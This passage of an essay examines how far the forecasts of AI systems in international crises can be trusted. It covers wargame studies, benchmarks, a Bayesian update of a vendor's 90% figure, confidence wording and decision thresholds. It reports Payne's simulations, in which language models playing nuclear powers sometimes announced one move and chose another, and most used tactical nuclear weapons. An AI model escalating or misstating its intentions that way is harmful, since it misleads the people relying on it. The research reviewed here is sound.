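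It is less clear how far the Freeciv scores apply to real states. Alexander argues that even if real events are harder to forecast, the gap between ordinary and causal forecasts may be similar in the game and in reality. That is plausible, but language models have read far more about governments than about Freeciv's computer players, so they may do better on real crises. They may also do worse, because the computer players follow fixed rules. Lee, Merrill and Karger warn that skill measured against such players may not carry over to adaptive, human-like adversaries.

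### What a simulated adversary can show

A developer could also ask a language model to play the neighbor, then run the simulation as many times as needed, both with and without reinforcing the border. The results support a forecast about the neighbor only if the model responds as the real state would. It is not enough for experts to find the model's behavior plausible, or for it to match what human players do in the same game.

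The National Security Institute at George Mason University tested the plausibility of a model's moves in November 2025. Fifteen defense attachés and senior officers from 12 NATO countries played against ChatGPT, which played Russia. The simulated crisis began when a Russian drilling platform, with a naval escort, anchored in Norway's economic zone near Svalbard. When Norway tried to board it, ChatGPT had Russia send armed coast guard ships, protest to the United Nations, ban exports of Arctic crude oil and release staged footage of the boarding.

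The attachés and four outside experts on Russia recognized this mix of pressure and deniability as plausible Russian behavior, but they found the model more measured than the Kremlin, partly because its instructions penalized escalation. It also made factual errors, such as offering Poland better terms on liquefied natural gas, which Russia does not sell to Poland. The most serious criticism here was that the model sometimes seemed to apply pressure whatever NATO did, because a simulated adversary that does this cannot show what difference a move makes. NSI concedes that validating the accuracy of such behavior is "inherently difficult."

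Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had three models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, each model forecast the other's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Claude Sonnet 4 used tactical nuclear weapons in 86% of its games, Gemini 3 Flash in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. Payne finds much in the models' reasoning that fits classic theories of strategy, so the play is plausible in that sense. But the results look very different from real crises between nuclear-armed states, none of which has led to nuclear use, although some of Payne's scenarios were more extreme than most real crises.

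The models' forecasts of one another are more informative, because Payne could check them. In games without a deadline, Claude's forecasts missed by an average of 85 points on a scale from −95 for surrender to 1,000 for all-out nuclear war. GPT-5.2's missed by 97 and Gemini's by 149. But the forecasts failed badly when a restrained opponent changed course. In one game with a deadline, after GPT-5.2 had shown restraint for 18 turns, Gemini forecast a conventional offensive on the next. GPT-5.2 instead chose a large nuclear campaign, which the game's random accident rule turned into all-out war. In another game, Gemini's reasoning included the possibility that its opponent's empty threats might hide a real strike, but it still forecast only a threat. Because the models were predicting other models, even the accurate forecasts provide little evidence about governments.

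The design of a game can also determine the result. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, gave AI players a border dispute between two nuclear-armed states. The players avoided war, and did so again after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. They used nuclear weapons only when League and Dawson told that side to resolve the dispute on its own terms. Because League and Dawson ran each version only a few times, they do not claim to know why their results differ from Payne's, whose players had set goals and chose from a menu of moves. Adl and Williams (2026), in *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances*, found in simulations of the Greenland dispute that all eight models they tested became more escalatory when the scenario raised the possibility of American coercion. If the firm obtained its 90% from a simulation, the buyer should ask what goals the simulated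 neighbor had and how much the figure changes when those goals change.

In *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026) gave six models the same briefings and choices that groups of MBA students had received in four crisis exercises. In the first round, the models made the same choice as the students between 25% and 54% of the time, depending on the model. In the second, agreement fell to between 16% and 33%. Each decision had three to six options, so random guessing would have matched the students between 17% and 33% of the time. Agreement was lowest in an exercise about tension over Greenland and highest in one about an American wildfire.

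The better models matched human players moderately well at the start, but hardly at all once the exercise depended on earlier moves. This weakness matters because the official at the border needs to predict replies to earlier moves. Some of the disagreement may be harmless, since two groups of students would not always make the same choice either. But the students were not officials, so even a model that copied them perfectly might be wrong about a government.

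*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model gives the same answer when asked the same question again. International relations experts wrote 151 scenarios, and the researchers varied the wording and the country making the decision. Eight models answered every version five times, for a total of about 380,000 responses. On questions about escalation, a model gave the same answer all five times in only 43% of cases. The share of answers that chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8% to 23% across models, and seven of the eight models chose these options most often when advising North Korea.

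That difference between countries may be sensible or a stereotype. The benchmark has no correct answers, so it cannot show which, and it does not test plausibility or compare the models with human players or real states. Jensen and colleagues do not present it as evidence that any model is fit for nuclear decisions. The benchmark does illustrate a mistake developers may make, which is to report a 90% chance that a real neighbor will stand down because a simulated one did so in nine runs out of ten. As with HCSS's 160 runs, that figure measures only how often the simulation produces a given result.

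None of these studies compared a simulated state's moves with those of the real state in the same crisis. Brennan and colleagues mention in a note that In-Q-Tel has already connected Snow Globe to 496 historical crises from the International Crisis Behavior project, for use as ready-made scenarios. A tester could have the software play one side and compare its moves with what that side's government did, though the model may have learned from its training data how the crisis went.

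Current standoffs would give cleaner evidence. Before a government decides whether to send an extra patrol or a formal protest, a tester could run the simulation with and without that step and seal both sets of predictions. The tester would later score the set that assumed the choice the government made. These small moves are common enough to provide dozens of cases in a few years, which could show whether the simulated neighbor responds to patrols and protests as the real one does. But reinforcing the border is a much larger step, and the neighbor's leaders may not yet know how they would answer it.

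## Deciding how much confidence to allow

No test described so far can confirm the firm's 90% forecast, but an official can estimate the probability that the border crisis will end without serious fighting from the firm's record and the history of similar crises. The most natural assumptions give about 92%. Other reasonable assumptions give from 63% to 99%, so the official also has to decide how much should depend on the estimate.

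### Updating the base rate

The calculation starts from the base rate in Rao's figures, which is that 81% of crises that began with a nonviolent military move did not escalate. As before, we assume for now that not escalating is the same as standing down, and we count the firm's forecast as "no warning."

The next step is to measure how well the system has told the two outcomes apart. It gave no warning in 23 of the 24 crises that stayed below serious fighting and in 2 of the 6 that escalated. The likelihood ratio compares these two rates:

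(23/24) / (2/6) ≈ 2.9.

The system's silence is therefore about 2.9 times likelier before a peaceful outcome than before escalation. If the ratio were 1, its silence would be worthless as evidence. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, multiplies the odds of standing down by this ratio:

(0.81/0.19) × 2.9 ≈ 12.3.

Odds of 12.3 to 1 are a probability of 12.3/13.3, or about 92%. This is close to the firm's forecast of 90% only by coincidence, because the calculation doesn't use the 90% figure. The probability based on history alone was already 81%, and the system added 11 points.

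If the analyst starts from all crises since 1945, 58% of which did not escalate, the same record gives 80%. The table shows both results and how they would change if the system had missed one more or one fewer escalation.

| Escalations the system missed | Starting from 81% | Starting from 58% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 6 | 96% | 89% |
| 2 of 6 (actual record) | 92% | 80% |
| 3 of 6 | 89% | 73% |

The choice of reference class changes the result by about 12 percentage points, and a single escalation can change it by up to nine. The 24 quiet crises affect it much less. If the system had raised a second false alarm among them, the first result would still be 92%.

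With six cases, the miss rate is very uncertain, and its 95% interval runs from 4% to 78%. Repeating the calculation with each end of that interval gives a range of 84% to 99% in place of the 92%, and 63% to 97% in place of the 80%. At 84%, the system adds only three points to the base rate.

### Allowing for what the record hides

The calculation also assumes that the system's forecast adds information that the base rate does not already include. Suppose the four escalations the system caught had all begun with violence, and it had only learned to associate violent triggers with escalation. The analyst has already used the trigger to choose the 81% class, so multiplying by 2.9 would count the same fact twice, and the right answer would be close to 81%. To check this, the buyer should ask for the system's results on crises with nonviolent triggers alone, though very few of those will have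 escalated.

Related cases widen the range further. If the six escalations came from three pairs of rivals, two from each pair, and the system caught both escalations for two pairs and missed both for the third, its record would amount to one miss in three independent cases. The estimate would stay at 92%, but the range would run from 82% to almost 100%.

Leakage lowers the estimate itself. If one of the four correct warnings came from a memory of the outcome, the system would have missed three of six without it, and the estimate would fall to 89%. If all four did, the system would have no skill at spotting escalation, and the official's confidence would return to about 80%.

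How the crisis arose also matters. If the neighbor expected reinforcement and massed its troops anyway, it is probably more determined than the average state in the cases that produced the 81% figure. No base rate is readily available for such challengers, but starting from 58% would at least move the estimate in the right direction.

The adversary may also have changed since the system was trained. Pascal (2026), in *Decapitation Strikes and the Problem of Strategic Prediction*, argues that new leaders are harder to predict because they have no record in their posts. American and Israeli strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, on the first day of the 2026 war and later killed other senior figures. Pascal offers this turnover as one possible reason why Iran's refusal to yield surprised Washington. The article is an opinion piece and does not test the claim, but a system trained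 on a dead leader's decisions would have the same difficulty predicting the successor's.

An analyst who thinks the record deserves only partial weight can raise the likelihood ratio to a power between 0, which gives the record no weight, and 1, which gives it full weight. With a power of one half, the ratio falls from 2.9 to 1.7, and the two estimates become 88% and 70%. The analyst should choose the power, like the reference class, before seeing the forecast.

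These figures all concern serious fighting. If standing down means pulling the troops back, a base rate near 50% is more realistic, and the same ratio would give 74%. Even 74% is generous, because the firm has never tested whether its system can tell a withdrawal from a long standoff. We also can't tell from any of these figures whether reinforcing the border would help.

### Probability and confidence

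In the spring of 2011, US officials debated whether Osama bin Laden was living in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. Their estimates of the probability ranged from 30% or 40% to 95%, and President Barack Obama found the discussion confusing. Friedman and Zeckhauser (2015), in *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability*, argue that such a range can always be condensed into a single number that is clearer and logically equivalent. In an interview carried by the radio station WUSF (2014), Friedman said that the analysts should have given Obama a weighted average of their views and said how confident they were in it.

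*The Point Of Probabilities*, on the economist John Kay's website, is more skeptical of the numbers. It quotes Obama's complaint that he was getting "probabilities that disguised uncertainty" and disputes Friedman and Zeckhauser's view that he had settled on odds of about 50–50.

Friedman and Zeckhauser are right about decisions that must be made immediately. An official who gives equal weight to the 92% and 80% estimates should act as if the chance were 86%, however wide the range. Obama's complaint is valid when there is time to learn more, because a single number does not show how easily it might change. Friedman and Zeckhauser themselves consider a statement of confidence most useful when it shows how far new information could shift the estimate.

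Suppose a satellite will photograph the border tomorrow, and that armies set up field hospitals in 60% of crises that escalate but only 10% of those that don't (both rates are invented). If the photographs show hospitals, the 92% falls to 67%. If they don't, it rises to about 97%. An official who knew this might reasonably wait a day for the photographs.

"Confidence" can also refer to the reliability of the evidence, the range of reasonable opinion, or the responsiveness of a judgment to new information. Friedman and Zeckhauser (2018) separate these three in *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making*. In their experiment, each separately affected how national security professionals judged high-stakes decisions. For the border, the evidence is six escalations, reasonable opinion ranges at least from 80% to 92%, and tomorrow's photographs could shift the estimate by 25 points. If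 the analyst reported only "low confidence", the official wouldn't know which of these problems the analyst meant.

*Analytic Standards* (2015), better known as Intelligence Community Directive 203, is the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's rule on how American intelligence agencies express uncertainty. It distinguishes how likely an event is from how confident the analyst is in the basis for that judgment, and forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. Analysts should also explain what causes the uncertainty and name the signs that would change it.

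A 2019 paper released by the US government's National Intelligence University (NIU 2024) found that, despite the rule, agencies still disagreed about what confidence levels meant and seemed to default to "moderate." According to the paper, it is plausible to write that Sylvania will probably invade Freedonia, with moderate confidence, but nonsensical to write that Sylvania will almost certainly invade, with low confidence.

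An analyst who has little confidence in a forecasting system can still sensibly put the chance of avoiding war at 92%, because most of that 92% comes from the base rate. The same analyst could not sensibly call an invasion almost certain, because invasions are rare and only strong evidence could make one that likely.

### Wording the forecast

A report to the official at the border might read:

> The chance of serious fighting in this crisis is between 8% and 20%. Most of this estimate comes from the history of similar crises, and the rest from the forecasting system. Confidence in the estimate is low because the system's record includes only six crises that escalated, and the system missed two of them. There is no tested estimate of how reinforcing the border would change the risk. If field hospitals appeared near the border, the chance of serious fighting would rise to between 33% and 60%.

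The report gives numbers because the directive's standard terms are too broad here. ODNI uses "very unlikely" for anything from 5% to 20%, so the term would cover both an 8% risk and a 20% risk, though the second is two and a half times the first. The report also gives the chance of war instead of the chance of peace, since a fall from 92% to 80% sounds milder than a rise from 8% to 20%.

The analyst should give a range when defensible base rates disagree, or when the system's answer depends on how the question is worded. Earlier research reviewed by Jensen and colleagues found that rewording a crisis prompt changes language models' decisions. The analyst should therefore ask the border question in several wordings, run each one several times, and report the spread.

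Sometimes the system should give no figure of its own, for example when it is asked about the chance of nuclear use, where there are no past cases to check its skill against, or when its forecast jumps because the question mentions an irrelevant detail. But refusing can become a habit that protects the forecaster. ODNI tells analysts not to avoid difficult judgments to minimize the risk of being wrong. When the system declines, the analyst should still give the official the base rate and a list of the facts that would improve on it.

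### Matching the evidence to the decision

Whether 92% is high enough depends on what the government would do with it. Suppose that relying on the forecast gains *G* if the neighbor stands down and loses *L* if it does not. With a probability *p* of standing down, relying on it pays on average when

*p* × *G* > (1 − *p*) × *L*, or *p* > *L*/(*G* + *L*).

The losses below are invented, but they show how quickly the requirement rises.

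| Decision that relies on the neighbor standing down | Loss if wrong, per unit gained if right | Probability needed |
|---|---|---|
| Move two analysts to another dispute for a day | 1 | 50% |
| Delay calling up reservists for a week | 3 | 75% |
| Send the only reserve brigade to another front | 20 | 95% |
| Clear the border minefields as a concession | 100 | 99% |

Estimates of 92% and 80% are both high enough for the first two decisions but not for the others, so the government can delay calling up its reservists without settling the argument over reference classes. But if the true figure were 63%, even that delay would be a mistake. Tomorrow's photographs matter most for the decision about the brigade. If they show no field hospitals, the estimate rises to about 97% and moving the brigade becomes worthwhile, at least for an analyst who trusts the 81% base rate.

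Using forecasts to decide which disputes analysts should watch requires the least evidence, because the system only has to rank disputes better than chance. The ministry can also move the analysts back the next morning.

Officials don't need a record of the system's accuracy to use it to challenge a plan, because they can check its objections themselves. If the objection is that the reinforcement plan assumes the roads will stay open, an engineer can find out whether they will. The Carnegie Endowment (2024), a think tank, suggests using AI this way to test leaders' assumptions and attack their preferred strategy. It also warns that AI could make groupthink worse, which might happen if officials asked the system only for reasons to go ahead.

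For a reversible step, the government should want the machine to have a record of beating the base rate, preferably on forecasts sealed before the outcome. It should also check that the step is reversible. A battalion can go home next week, but withdrawing it will politically damage a leader who has publicly sworn to keep it at the border.

The standard should be much higher for an irreversible step that depends on the adversary's response. The forecaster should have a record of calibrated forecasts about how adversaries responded to similar moves. Neither the firm nor the systems in the studies described above have such a record. The government may still have to take such a step, but it should not base that decision on the firm's 90%.

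### Leaders who are already sure

These limits help only if leaders respect them. Calabria (2026), in *Folly, Persuasion, and Deceit*, expects AI to make decision-makers overconfident in nuclear crises, and the danger to grow as the systems improve. A leader who overestimates how vulnerable an enemy's forces are may be more willing to strike first. Calabria adds that the sophistication that reduces an AI's routine errors also makes it better at misleading people.

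Yarhi-Milo (2026), in *What Happens When AI Is the President's Advisor?*, warns that AI may repeat leaders' own assumptions to them "with the authority of objective analysis." In the border case, this could happen if a minister who favored reinforcement asked for a forecast based on a briefing written by the minister's own staff. The 90% would then look like independent support for the minister's view, even though it rested on the same assumptions.

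Neither warning is a measurement, but experiments give some reason to take both seriously. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) had 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point identify aircraft. After most answers, the cadets received a recommendation from an AI or a human analyst. They changed their answers 8.5% of the time when told the adviser had been extensively tested, and 4.6% when told it was still undergoing testing. Whether the adviser was an AI or a human made little difference.

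Kahn and colleagues see this as a sign of well-judged trust, and officers should listen more to a tested system. But the researchers chose at random whether each recommendation was right, so the adviser with the better description was no more accurate, and the cadets had only the description to judge by. The label "validated on 30 crises" in a sales brochure could have the same effect on a ministry, which is a good reason to let an independent auditor, rather than the seller, decide when a system may carry it.

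A fluent explanation can also raise trust without improving accuracy. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) cites research in which people overestimated a language model's accuracy when it explained its answer. It adds that a model can make an explanation more or less persuasive regardless of how confident it is. It also cites work in which people made better decisions when they saw the uncertainty than when they saw the prediction alone. The official should therefore see the range and the six escalations before reading the system's account of the neighbor's motives.

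### When the human advisers are untested too

A minister could fairly object that this holds the machine to a standard no ambassador or general has met. Nobody has scored the general's past forecasts either, and with troops already at the border, the government has to choose.

Good evidence supports the objection. In *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), Friedman analyzed more than 60,000 probability judgments by nearly 2,000 national security officials from over 40 NATO allies and partners. When the officials gave a statement a 90% chance of being true, it was true 57% of the time. When they were completely certain, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. Their average Brier score was 0.280, worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by answering 50% to everything.

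The officials answered survey questions, mostly about current facts, without the research that goes into a real assessment, so Friedman presents the results as a measure of intuition. Studies of finished intelligence work show more mixed results. The Canadian analysts in Mandel and Barnes's study were underconfident, and American estimates on nuclear proliferation were overconfident at first but improved over time. Some human forecasters therefore have a longer published record than the firm's system.

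People can also improve with very little training. Friedman gave some officials about two minutes of reading on how overconfident earlier groups had been. They scored 0.274, compared with 0.291 for officials who didn't get the reading (lower scores are better). That was still worse than always answering 50%, but the firm should show its customers that it can correct its own system's overconfidence at least as well.

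In the survey, Friedman gave different officials opposite versions of the same question, and their average probabilities added up to 110% instead of 100%. A buyer can also check the firm's system this way, by asking for the chance that the neighbor will stand down and, separately, for the chance that it will not. If the answers add up to more than 100%, at least one is too high.

Rejecting a good system can be as dangerous as trusting a bad one. Kahn and colleagues recall that in 1988 the combat system of the warship USS *Vincennes* correctly identified an Iranian aircraft as a civilian airliner. The crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification and shot the plane down.

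The objection is a reason to compare the system with the advice the government would otherwise use. The ministry can give its advisers and the system the same questions, seal both sets of answers, and score them later. The advisers should answer before they see the machine's forecast, or their agreement with it will prove nothing. If the system does better, the ministry should give its forecasts more weight, even if its record is far from perfect. Until there are enough scores to compare, the advisers and the system can both use the base rate, which takes almost no effort to work out.

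But the advisers' weakness does not make the firm's 90% more accurate. If neither the machine nor the general has a record on such forecasts, both forecasts should stay closer to the base rate. Suppose a careful test showed that events the system gave a 90% chance happened 75% of the time. The system would be much more reliable than the officials in Friedman's survey, and the ministry would be right to prefer it. Yet the risk that the neighbor would not stand down would be 25%, not 10%, and at that risk even delaying the reservists for a week would bring no net benefit.
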